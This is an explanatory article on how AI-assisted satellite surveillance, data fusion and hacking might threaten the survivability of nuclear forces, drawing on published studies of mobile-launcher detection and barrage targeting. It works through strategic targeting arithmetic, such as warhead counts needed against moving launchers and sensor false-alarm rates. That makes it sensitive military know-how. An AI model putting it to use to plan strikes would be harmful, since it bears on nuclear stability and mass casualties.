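# AI surveillance and hacking as threats to survivable nuclear forces

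## What keeps a nuclear force survivable

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the adversary believes that its target could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Such retaliation is called a second strike. A nuclear force is survivable if enough of it would survive a first strike and still receive orders for the country to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that as long as two nuclear powers can each inflict unacceptable damage in return, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

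Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch or intercepting them. The same missiles and intelligence can serve both aims. A government that believes nuclear war is coming anyway may think it worthwhile to destroy half of the enemy's weapons, but half would be nowhere near enough for a government deciding whether to start a war.

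Strategists disagree about how many weapons must survive a first strike for deterrence to work. Some hold that the defender must be confident that enough warheads would reach their targets to devastate the attacker. Others accept a looser standard called first-strike uncertainty, under which the attacker is deterred because it cannot be sure of destroying every weapon, even if retaliation is not assured.

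### Ways to survive, and what each depends on

A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube. It cannot move, and civilian researchers with commercial satellite images have found China's new ones, so it is protected by its resistance to blast and by the number of warheads an attacker must use to destroy it. Suppose one warhead destroys a silo with probability *p*, and the attacker aims *n* warheads at each of *N* silos. If the warheads fail independently, the expected number of surviving silos is *N* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 400 silos, two warheads for each and an illustrative *p* of 0.8, the attacker uses 800 warheads and an expected 16 silos survive.

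*America's Strategic Deterrent*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, bases its case for silos on the number of warheads an attacker must use to destroy them. This argument is good only against an attacker with few accurate warheads to spare. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, simulates American submarine-launched warheads striking Chinese silos. The expected number of surviving missiles is zero for the 2025 force and no more than two or three for 2035, even if China fills its new silo fields.

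An attacker also needs fewer missiles to destroy silos when each missile carries several independently aimed warheads. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Leaders who fear losing their silo missiles this way may feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis.

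A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It relies on movement and concealment rather than armour, and it survives if the attacker does not know where it is when the warheads arrive. It can hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. In peacetime, however, most launchers sit in garrisons whose positions an attacker can map years ahead. Their safety therefore depends on a timely order to disperse as well as on evading the enemy's surveillance.

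Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), nuclear-powered boats that carry long-range nuclear missiles, hide in a far larger space. Seawater blocks almost all radar, so submarines are detected mainly by sound, and modern boats add little to the noise of the ocean. Their protection depends on quiet machinery, room to patrol and leaving port without being followed. A navy with noisier boats can keep them in a bastion, meaning home waters protected by its other forces. Missing even one boat could be ruinous for an attacker. Winter-Levy put a single submarine's load at up to 200 warheads. American boats probably carry fewer. Kristensen and Korda estimate four or five warheads on each missile, or 80 to 100 on a boat with 20 missiles.

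Bombers are vulnerable on the ground and survive by taking off or scattering in time. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in cargo trucks attacked Russian bomber bases. CSIS cites experts who believe the raid damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda record a smaller drop, from about 67 aircraft to about 60. The two figures measure different things, since the 70 percent figure includes damaged aircraft and excludes those that were already unfit to fly.

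Launch on warning means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The missile no longer has to survive a strike, but the state depends on its sensors, its communications and a decision made within minutes, possibly on a false alarm. Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise such a launch. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Defense Department reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cautions that new silos and rapid-launch drills do not prove a formal change of policy, because both would also help China to disperse its forces quickly in a crisis.

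### How the large arsenals divide their weapons

Most public figures on nuclear forces come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The table below draws on two papers from that series, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, both published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, and on Kristensen and Korda for the United States. The same small team produced all three sources, so agreement among them doesn't independently confirm the figures. Official numbers have also become scarcer because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent.

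| Estimates for 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable long-range bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | about 1,670 | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| All warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |

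The United States has no mobile land-based launchers. Winter-Levy says this is because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways. A better way to find such launchers would therefore threaten Russian and Chinese weapons but not American ones. The United States relies mostly on submarines to keep its force survivable, and they carry about 970 of its 1,670 deployed strategic warheads.

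Russia keeps more than half of its ICBMs on trucks. The Notebook and a separate count, *Current status*, both give 198 mobile launchers, but *Current status*, which covers January 2026, gives a smaller silo force. Its total of about 310 ICBMs is too low to include the 40 old SS-18 missiles that the Notebook still counts. The mobile figure is therefore more reliable than the silo figure.

China's launcher numbers need more careful interpretation because some launchers may be empty or have no nuclear role. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the 320 silos in three new desert fields hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no signs of widespread loading in commercial imagery, but this does not rule it out. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a regional-range missile. The Notebook assumes that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role. This mix of nuclear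 and non-nuclear launchers is an example of entanglement, in which non-nuclear forces and operations are intertwined with nuclear ones.

China's six missile submarines are a weaker force than their number suggests. They are noisy by American and Russian standards, and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite images on 8 March 2026 showed four of the boats at their base on Hainan and the other two at a shipyard.

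China also stores nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles. In a crisis, specialised units would have to move warheads by road or rail and fit them before many of the launchers could fire a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and colleagues think this is workable, since a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension. They argue that no enemy could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. CSIS, however, simulated a strike in the 2030s on a larger Chinese mobile force already on high alert, and at most 22 launchers survived, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Both assessments leave China with some means of retaliating. Thirty warheads would meet the standard of first-strike uncertainty, but might not satisfy a Chinese planner who wants retaliation assured.

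Britain relies on submarines alone to carry its nuclear weapons. It has four, and keeps at least one on patrol at all times with about 40 warheads aboard. An enemy that found that submarine would have found Britain's entire survivable force. The government plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, but the bombs they would carry are American and would stay in American custody.

### Getting the order through

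Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, command posts, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates this machinery from the authority that leaders exercise through it. Shanahan, a lieutenant general who writes from the American side, lists five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command:

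- force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces;
- planning: preparing and revising options for the use of nuclear weapons;
- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events;
- decision-making: reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use the weapons;
- force direction: carrying out the decision, including an order to stop.

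The system must do this during and after an attack. It is also large. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many non-nuclear networks feed into them.

A missile that survives an attack deters only if an order to fire can reach it or someone near it already has authority to fire. Submarines are hard to reach because the seawater that hides them from radar also blocks most radio. Each British submarine therefore carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. As a back-up, Russia has three launchers called Sirena-M, which carry launch-code transmitters in place of warheads. China's published arrangements, by contrast, emphasize central control. Analysts whom Kristensen and colleagues cite describe six stages of alert, and even at the highest, base commanders may launch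 only after a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.

Giving officers advance authority to launch nuclear weapons makes an attack on the command system less useful, but it also makes an officer more likely to fire by mistake or without permission. A government can reduce that danger by keeping all launch authority at the centre, but retaliation then depends on a working communications link.

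### Three routes to disarming a rival

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways to take away a rival's second strike. The attacker can destroy the weapons themselves, which requires knowing the location of every silo, mobile launcher and submarine. It can disable the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks so that surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it can use missile defences to intercept whatever the rival still launches.

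The routes combine by multiplication. If a state has *N* warheads, a share *s* survives the attack, a share *c* of the survivors receives a valid order, and defences stop a share *d* of those launched, then *N* × *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*) warheads arrive, leaving aside technical failures. With 300 warheads, a tenth surviving, half of those under orders and a fifth intercepted, 12 arrive. An attacker has to destroy launchers and submarines one by one, and destroying one does little to help destroy the next. A failure at the top of a command system, however, could keep orders from reaching many weapons at once, though back-up transmitters and launch authority delegated in advance exist to prevent this.

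Artificial intelligence could affect both the search for weapons and attacks on nuclear command. Shanahan warns that a system able to reliably locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate, and strengthen incentives to strike first. A government's fear of a disarming strike would be enough to cause this harm, even if no one carried one out.

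AI that analyzes sensor data also maps floods and tracks shipping, and AI that finds flaws in software helps the software's owners repair them. How much could the same abilities help a state find a rival's nuclear weapons or break into the systems that command them? Proposals to deter dangerous AI projects would require rival powers to decide whether they can tolerate such uses, meaning accept them without sabotage, attack or other punishment.

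## Finding mobile missile launchers with satellites and machine learning

To find a mobile launcher, an intelligence service has to aim a sensor at the right place while the launcher is there, spot a possible launcher in the data, decide whether it is one, and report its position before it moves. Machine learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from examples, mostly speeds up the middle two steps, but it cannot find a launcher that no satellite has imaged.

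During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors have since made hiding less effective at protecting launchers. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on their article, compares the tools of 1991 with newer ones: improved radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground, and faster ways to process data and send it to commanders.

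Lieber and Press divide the search for mobile launchers into three tasks. In peacetime, analysts study the missile force's garrisons, patrol routes, habits and communications. In war, wide-area sensors detect possible targets, usually in too little detail to tell what they are. Sharper sensors then identify each possible target and determine its position.

### What each sensor collects

Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies. The detail in their images depends on resolution, which is roughly the size of the smallest visible feature. *Resolution Matters* (2023), published by 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, compares images of one shipyard at different resolutions. Little besides large buildings and concrete piers is visible at ten metres, while smaller buildings, roads and boats appear at three. Lieber and Press put the resolution of the best commercial images at about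 30 centimetres and that of American spy satellites, reportedly, at less than 10. A launcher 20 metres long would be two pixels long in a ten-metre image and more than 60 pixels long in a 30-centimetre one.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. A SAR satellite sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes it receives along its path, which produces images as detailed as those from a much larger antenna. Private companies now sell SAR images. Undated lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list a resolution of one metre for the company ICEYE and half a metre for Capella Space.

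Ordinary SAR images show parked vehicles much better than moving ones. Moving-target radar detects moving vehicles using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object approaches or recedes. *Seize the Highest Hill*, an article in the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, explains that radar can use this effect to pick out moving objects against the background at hundreds of miles. A launcher that stops produces no such shift, so a searcher needs both kinds of radar.

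Lieber and Press write that civilian radar satellites can already detect moving trucks across a strip of ground 150 kilometres wide. The studies they cite support this less directly than that implies. One used the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 to measure the position and speed of cars and trucks. Another used the same satellite to scan strips 150 kilometres wide for ships at sea. One of the ship study's authors told Lieber and Press that the method should also work for trucks on land.

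Intercepted signals can reveal a launcher outside every camera's view if its crew or escorts transmit. Ground sensors can watch a single road junction for months or years. Press writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a December 2023 symposium, that these sensors use vibration, sound and radiation to identify passing vehicles and in some cases their cargo. Someone must first plant them in a rival's territory, near a road the launchers will use.

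### Radar coverage of North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press calculated how well satellites could watch North Korea's roads during a hypothetical American-led operation to destroy a small force of North Korean mobile missiles. They made a digital map of the roads and used mapping software to work out which stretches a satellite could see from each position, given the mountains in between. They then counted how often satellites pass through the positions with a useful view.

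A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres to the side of the Korean Peninsula could observe 90 percent of the roads on average. A typical radar satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. The United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel had 20 military and intelligence radar satellites between them, and if they shared their data, North Korean crews would have as few as 24 minutes between passes. (The rounded averages give 20 × 2.5 = 50 passes a day, or one every 29 minutes.)

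The result depends heavily on the sharing, because only six of the 20 satellites were American. At 2.5 passes a day each, those six would provide 15 passes a day, or one every 96 minutes if evenly spaced. Better image recognition would not shorten this gap, but more satellites would. With 100, one would pass about every six minutes.

Drones can watch continuously, but from fewer places. Lieber and Press modelled four radar drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory. They also modelled four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a suspected launcher found by another sensor.

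| Sensors in the North Korean case | Share of roads they could observe | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites, on a usable pass | 90% on average | Gaps between passes |
| Four drones outside the border | 54% | Range and mountains |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84% | Air defences, and the need for another sensor to direct them |
| Both groups of drones | 97% | The limits of each group |

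These percentages measure the share of roads within view, not the share of launchers found. A launcher in a tunnel or under a bridge is hidden from view, and satellite radar shows only that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck. Keeping four drones in position throughout a conflict would take at least 12 aircraft, not counting losses to air defences.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls the road analysis impressive but warns that readers may overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press say that their results do not apply directly to China or Russia, which are larger and have different terrain, bigger arsenals and more modern defences. Lieber and Press still believe that better sensors are making Chinese and Russian forces more vulnerable, though more slowly. The road calculation does not test that belief, and it leaves out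 the two countries that own most of the world's mobile intercontinental missiles.

Other critics focus on the gaps between satellite passes. An unsigned research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* argues that gaps of tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unobserved. Lieber and Press assume that a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, which would take it 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) says that existing scholarship vastly underestimates the difficulty of tracking launchers because it assumes that crews will operate them badly. Lieber and Press had already argued that dashing between shelters requires precise knowledge of satellite orbits and leaves little room for error. Both points can be true, since a well-drilled crew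 with good orbital data would fare much better than a crew without it.

### Recognising a launcher in the images

Satellites collect far more images than people can examine. The clearest published measure of how much machine learning helps comes from a University of Missouri study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained neural networks, programs that learn visual features from labelled examples, to find air-defence missile sites. They had fewer than 100 Chinese sites to train on, and their best network averaged 98.2 percent accuracy in tests on the Chinese data.

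The team then searched about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area somewhat larger than Austria. The software cut the images into about 19.6 million overlapping tiles and flagged roughly 9,300 of them. A second program grouped neighbouring flagged tiles into about 2,100 candidate sites and ranked them. Four people with no experience of image analysis reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes.

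Searching with the neural network's help was about 81 times faster than a visual search of an equivalent area, which implies that the visual search would take some 57 hours. Accuracy was nearly the same, with an F1 score of about 90 percent. F1 combines the share of real sites that the searchers found with the share of their reports that were correct. People still made the final decisions after the network narrowed the search.

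A mobile launcher is harder to find than the sites in this experiment. An air-defence site typically has four to six launch pads around a central command post, often with roads between them, and this layout remains when the vehicles leave. Marcum and colleagues could not tell which sites were active by looking for launch vehicles, because crews routinely move the vehicles or store them in nearby buildings. The network learned to recognise the pads and roads. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018), a paper on finding small objects in satellite images, notes that this kind of search works when the only objects of interest are hundreds of metres across.

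Software can also recognise vehicles. Marcum and colleagues cite a 96 percent score on a standard collection of airborne radar images of 15 kinds of target, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. That score measures how well a program identifies a vehicle in an image that already contains one. In a search of a whole province, almost all the images contain no launcher, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

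A shortage of training images also limits detection. ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image-recognition software, has more than a million labelled photographs. The Missouri team had 2,570 valid examples after checking a public list of air-defence sites around the world, and the network could not use 361 of those because the sites were too large for its input window. Some labelled images show launchers on parade or outside their garrisons, but very few show launchers under netting in a forest, because an analyst has to find the launcher before labelling the image. Developers can make artificial images or photograph their own hidden vehicles, but software trained on these may not recognise a rival's methods of concealment.

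Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that machine learning could in principle sift large amounts of data to locate and follow launchers, but they caution that a disarming strike needs the results in real time. They also explain that an opponent can deceive the software by designing an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or by tampering with the training data so that the network learns incorrectly.

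Press is more optimistic about the searcher's prospects. He acknowledges that such deception could fool early algorithms, but expects more training data and faster processors to make hiding steadily harder. This is reasonable for signatures that a searcher can record repeatedly, such as the sound of a particular engine. It is less convincing for hiding methods that the defender saves for a war, because the searcher would have no recordings of them.

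### Combining sources and directing the next sensor

Fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture, and cueing uses a report from one sensor to aim another. For example, a radar satellite might detect a truck-sized object leaving a garrison and cue a drone to look closer. Without such a cue, the stealthy drones in the North Korean case would have to fly high to search for launchers themselves, and air-defence radars could detect them more easily there.

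Machine learning can match reports that differ in time, angle and detail, and choose which of hundreds of objects a scarce drone should inspect first, but it cannot make the drone arrive sooner or fill in periods when no sensor covered the area. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, describes radar and optical satellites combined with AI as capable of constant and almost real-time global surveillance. Whether they can watch a particular road that closely depends on how many satellites can observe it, how quickly their data reach an analyst, and whether the satellites survive. Burdette (2025), writing about a war over Taiwan, reports the conventional wisdom that the attacker has the overwhelming advantage in space.

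In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) argues that the greatest gains in finding launchers will come from outside the traditional spy agencies. Companies have already paid to develop the technology to track phones, vehicles and shoppers, and armed forces can adapt it. Bracken calls this "spin-on" innovation, the reverse of the spin-off from military research into civilian products. He expects rapid progress because commercial products change every few years, while a US Defense Department innovation cycle takes ten to twenty years.

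He borrows the marketing term "touchpoint", which means any contact between a company and a customer. In his analogy the missile is the customer and the intelligence service is the company. He counts 20 possible touchpoints, of which only four existed in the Cold War. Many of them involve the people and vehicles around a launcher:

- A hacked phone could show when a member of a missile crew leaves home for a base. Shops use the same technique, called geofencing, to learn when a customer enters a particular area.
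- Hacked traffic cameras could count the lorries on a few roads and so indicate the scale of an alert. Researchers in Hong Kong counted marchers at a demonstration with just seven iPads.
- Stolen maintenance records could show how often mechanics lubricate a launcher's engine, and hence how far it has driven.

AI would link these sources. If a camera read a known number plate, software could turn other cameras towards the streets ahead and send a drone to check. Bracken's case rests on combining technologies, much as Uber built a new business by joining mobile phones, digital maps and electronic payment. He does not claim that any single technology will always find the missile.

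The commercial examples show that the components work on people who are not hiding. A shop loses almost nothing by sending a coupon to the wrong person, and it can soon tell from its sales whether its guesses were good, whereas an intelligence service rarely gets such clear feedback. A missile force can also ban phones and avoid roads with cameras, and Bracken acknowledges that cameras are sparser outside cities. His methods are therefore better suited to mapping a force in peacetime and noticing that it has begun to disperse than to locating every launcher once it has dispersed. Early notice would still matter a great deal, because most launchers spend peacetime in known garrisons.

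### What the major powers are building

In 2020 Bracken wrote that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile targets. The United States wanted to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft, and Russia wanted to disrupt NATO's ability to move forces into eastern Europe. A system that tracks moving ships cannot necessarily find trucks in a forest, although the two tasks share satellites, communications and software.

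The best-known American programme is Project Maven, which applies machine learning to military images. Bracken, relying on press reports, says it was originally meant to put image recognition aboard small craft such as drones so that they could pick out objects of a certain size and shape. Such software could help find mobile launchers, which have a distinctive long, narrow outline. But software that recognises a launcher in clear drone video may still miss a camouflaged one in a satellite image.

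By December 2023 Press thought that no one should be surprised to read that AI was being used to search for mobile nuclear weapons. Civilian experiments have shown that radar satellites can detect moving targets, but the performance of intelligence satellites remains classified. Bracken describes the plans for these searches as highly secret in all three countries. Outsiders therefore have to make up detection rates, and a serious difficulty remains even when those rates are generous.

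### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million similar trucks. A detector flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the other trucks. It produces 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged truck is a launcher is about 9 percent. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but launchers are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than ten to one.

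Now suppose a second sensor with the same error rates examines the flagged trucks, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. It confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers and wrongly confirms only one of the 1,000 other trucks, so a truck that both sensors flag is a launcher about 99 percent of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from five to ten. A searcher who instead accepted an alarm from either sensor would miss almost no launchers, but would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

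More generally, let *N* be the number of launchers and *M* the number of other trucks. Each sensor flags a launcher with probability *h* and another truck with probability *f*. If *k* independent sensors all flag a truck, the chance that it is a launcher is

*N* × *h*ᵏ ÷ (*N* × *h*ᵏ + *M* × *f*ᵏ).

Because *f* is much smaller than *h*, each new sensor removes false alarms far faster than it loses launchers.

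Independence here means that an ordinary truck the first sensor wrongly flags is no more likely than any other ordinary truck to be flagged by the second. Real sensors are often not independent. A long crane lorry, for example, may resemble a launcher in both a radar image and a photograph. If the second sensor also flags a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms, 100 remain, and a truck that both sensors flag is a launcher only 47 percent of the time. Looking again with the same sensor helps even less, since whatever caused the first mistake is probably still there. Bracken treats the links between his data sources as an advantage, because a traffic jam on camera predicts a burst of phone calls. For the same reason, the calls add little new evidence once an analyst has the camera footage.

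Decoys are designed to fool several sensors at once. Suppose the defender adds 200 dummy launchers that each sensor flags as readily as real ones. About 90 launchers, 180 decoys and one ordinary truck would remain after checks by two sensors.

| Case | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged truck is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 90 | 1 | 99% |
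| Two sensors that share a tenth of their mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two sensors and 200 convincing decoys | 90 | about 180 | 33% |

If only one in three objects that look like launchers is real, adding a third or fourth sensor that the decoys also fool would not improve that proportion. The searcher needs a sensor that measures something the decoys do not copy. A wooden or inflatable dummy may have the right outline but lack the weight or engine noise of a loaded launcher, which a seismic or acoustic sensor beside the road might detect.

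Searching fewer trucks also reduces false alarms. If peacetime mapping shows that all 100 launchers must be among 10,000 trucks near known bases, the original detector produces only about ten false alarms, and a flagged truck is a launcher about nine times in ten. Mapping garrisons and routes is slow, but it can help as much as adding a second sensor. However, the search will miss any launcher that has left the mapped area.

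## From spotting a launcher to being able to destroy it

A confirmed sighting gives a launcher's position at one moment. The launcher can keep moving while analysts check the image, a commander decides whether to attack, and the weapon flies. If the launcher moves at speed *v* and a time *t* passes between the sighting and the explosion, it could be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where the sensor detected it. An attacker with no newer information would have to destroy everything inside that circle, an approach known as a barrage attack.

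### The size of a barrage

The circle has an area of π(*vt*)². Suppose each warhead destroys launchers within a radius *R*. Circles cannot cover an area without overlapping, so each warhead contributes less than its full π*R*². In the most economical pattern it contributes the hexagon that fits inside its circle, which has an area of about 2.6*R*². The number of warheads is therefore

*n* ≈ π(*vt*)² ÷ 2.6*R*² ≈ 1.2 × (*vt* ÷ *R*)².

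The estimate is good when *vt* is much larger than *R*. It is a minimum because some of the blast at the edge falls outside the circle.

Usable values come from Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. Li, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took his speeds from Chinese road rules and lorry specifications. The limit on the lowest grade of standard road is 20 kilometres an hour in uneven country and 40 in flat country, and most lorries of the right type have a top design speed of 90. His lethal radius for a 100-kiloton warhead is 2.875 kilometres. With those values the formula gives the following numbers of warheads for one launcher:

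| Time from sighting to explosion | 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 15 | 74 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 58 | 294 |

The smaller figures are the least exact. After five minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, for example, complete coverage takes four warheads rather than two. Larger warheads reduce the number needed, because blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive yield. Using 455-kiloton warheads, the larger type on American submarines, would cut the figures to a little over a third of their size.

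Li assumes a flight time of 14 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The 15-minute row therefore leaves one minute to analyse the image, decide and send the order. Other long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Only a weapon already close by, such as one on a drone overhead, could strike within five minutes.

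A drone would normally carry a conventional weapon, which destroys too small an area for a barrage to be practical. If each bomb can destroy a launcher within 50 metres, it would take more than 5,000 bombs to cover everywhere the launcher could go in five minutes at 40 kilometres an hour. An attacker using conventional weapons therefore has to keep the launcher in view until the weapon hits it.

Li concluded that movement alone would not protect a small Chinese force if the United States knew where its launchers were. He assumed 20 launchers and a less efficient blast pattern, which raises the 1.2 in the formula to about 1.6. Even if the launchers moved at 90 kilometres an hour on a dense road network, destroying each one would take about 80 warheads, or 1,600 in all. American submarines carried 1,632 warheads of the 100-kiloton type at the time.

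The numbers have since moved in China's favour. China now has 132 mobile ICBM launchers. If all of them were moving at 40 kilometres an hour, destroying them would take about 2,100 warheads at Li's figure of 16 per launcher, more than the entire deployed American strategic force. At 20 kilometres an hour, it would take only about 530. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how fast crews can drive a 55-tonne vehicle through hills and how many launchers are on the road.

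### Roads, prediction and faster analysis

A heavy launcher mostly keeps to roads, so the attacker can target only the roads. If an area has *d* kilometres of road per square kilometre, the circle contains *d*π(*vt*)² kilometres of road, and each warhead covers up to 2*R* of it. Li used China's average at the time, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes would then take about nine warheads instead of 15. Where roads are dense, targeting only the roads doesn't reduce the number of warheads, because the blasts still have to cover the whole circle.

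The reduction in warheads is much larger if the launcher is confined to a single road. The launcher can only have moved forwards or backwards, so *vt* ÷ *R* warheads are enough, which is four after 15 minutes and seven after 30. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose among roads or drive off them.

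Predicting the launcher's movement could further reduce the number of warheads needed. Suppose radar has measured a launcher's direction along a known road, and its speed as 40 kilometres an hour to within ten percent. After 15 minutes, its position would be uncertain by only a kilometre each way, and one warhead would be enough. This works only if the driver does not stop, turn off or change speed.

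The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) suggests borrowing methods from companies that anticipate demand. Uber sends cars to districts it expects to be busy, and FedEx moves aircraft to hubs before the parcels arrive. A missile hunter could likewise send drones to areas where launchers are likely to appear. Software can learn a missile force's habits if its crews use the same few routes in every exercise, but not if they choose their turns at random.

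AI can help the attacker more reliably by shortening the time between sighting and launch. Suppose analysts need ten minutes to confirm a sighting and the missile flies for 14. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would have 24 minutes to get away, and the attacker would need 37 warheads to cover the area it could have reached. If software cut the ten minutes to one, the number would fall to 15. Eliminating that last minute would only reduce it to 13, because the missile would still take 14 minutes to arrive.

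Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would overcome this limit, but American nuclear missiles cannot receive them. Fetter and Sankaran attribute this to fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. An ordinary ballistic warhead also cannot steer once the missile releases it, about ten minutes after launch. Manoeuvring warheads and hypersonic gliders could adjust their aim, but the United States would have to develop new long-range missiles and deploy them in large numbers.

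### Following a whole force from orbit

A disarming strike requires following every launcher, and Horowitz and colleagues regard doing so on the necessary timetable as a key hurdle. Optical satellites are poorly suited to the task because the places they must watch are rarely all in daylight and free of cloud at the same time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were in daylight and under mostly clear sky for 64 of 8,760 hours.

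The remaining option is radar, and the most detailed public attempt to work out what radar tracking would require is *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed a set of satellite constellations and simulated their orbits. He then estimated how often each constellation would detect launchers using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times under randomly varied conditions. He used a second model to represent the seeker's uncertainty about where the launchers were, and a third to plan an attack that covered the uncertain areas with a pattern of blasts, much as in the barrage formula.

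MacDonald ran the combined model against two adversaries based on real nuclear forces, one comparable to the United States and one weaker. Tracking took 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

The number is high because uncertainty about the launcher's location accumulates. The Stanton Foundation proposal, for a very similar project, treats the seeker's knowledge as a probability distribution, a map of how likely the launcher is to be in each place. A detection shrinks the distribution to a point, and a search that finds nothing narrows it by ruling out some routes. The distribution spreads again during gaps in coverage.

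Lieber and Press calculated 24-minute gaps in satellite coverage of North Korea. If a launcher can travel 16 kilometres in each gap, hides whenever a satellite passes and is never found again, a barrage would need about 37 warheads after one gap, 149 after two and 334 after three. The missile's flight time would increase all three numbers. A searcher may have to track the whole force for days or weeks before a possible attack, so even a small chance of losing each launcher matters.

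### Whether cheap satellites change the price

MacDonald's price is close to what older estimates for large military satellites imply. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO priced the most capable system it studied, with 21 radar satellites, at $33–46 billion to design and build and another $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years. Scaling these figures up to 50 satellites gives roughly $160–230 billion. The 21 satellites could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

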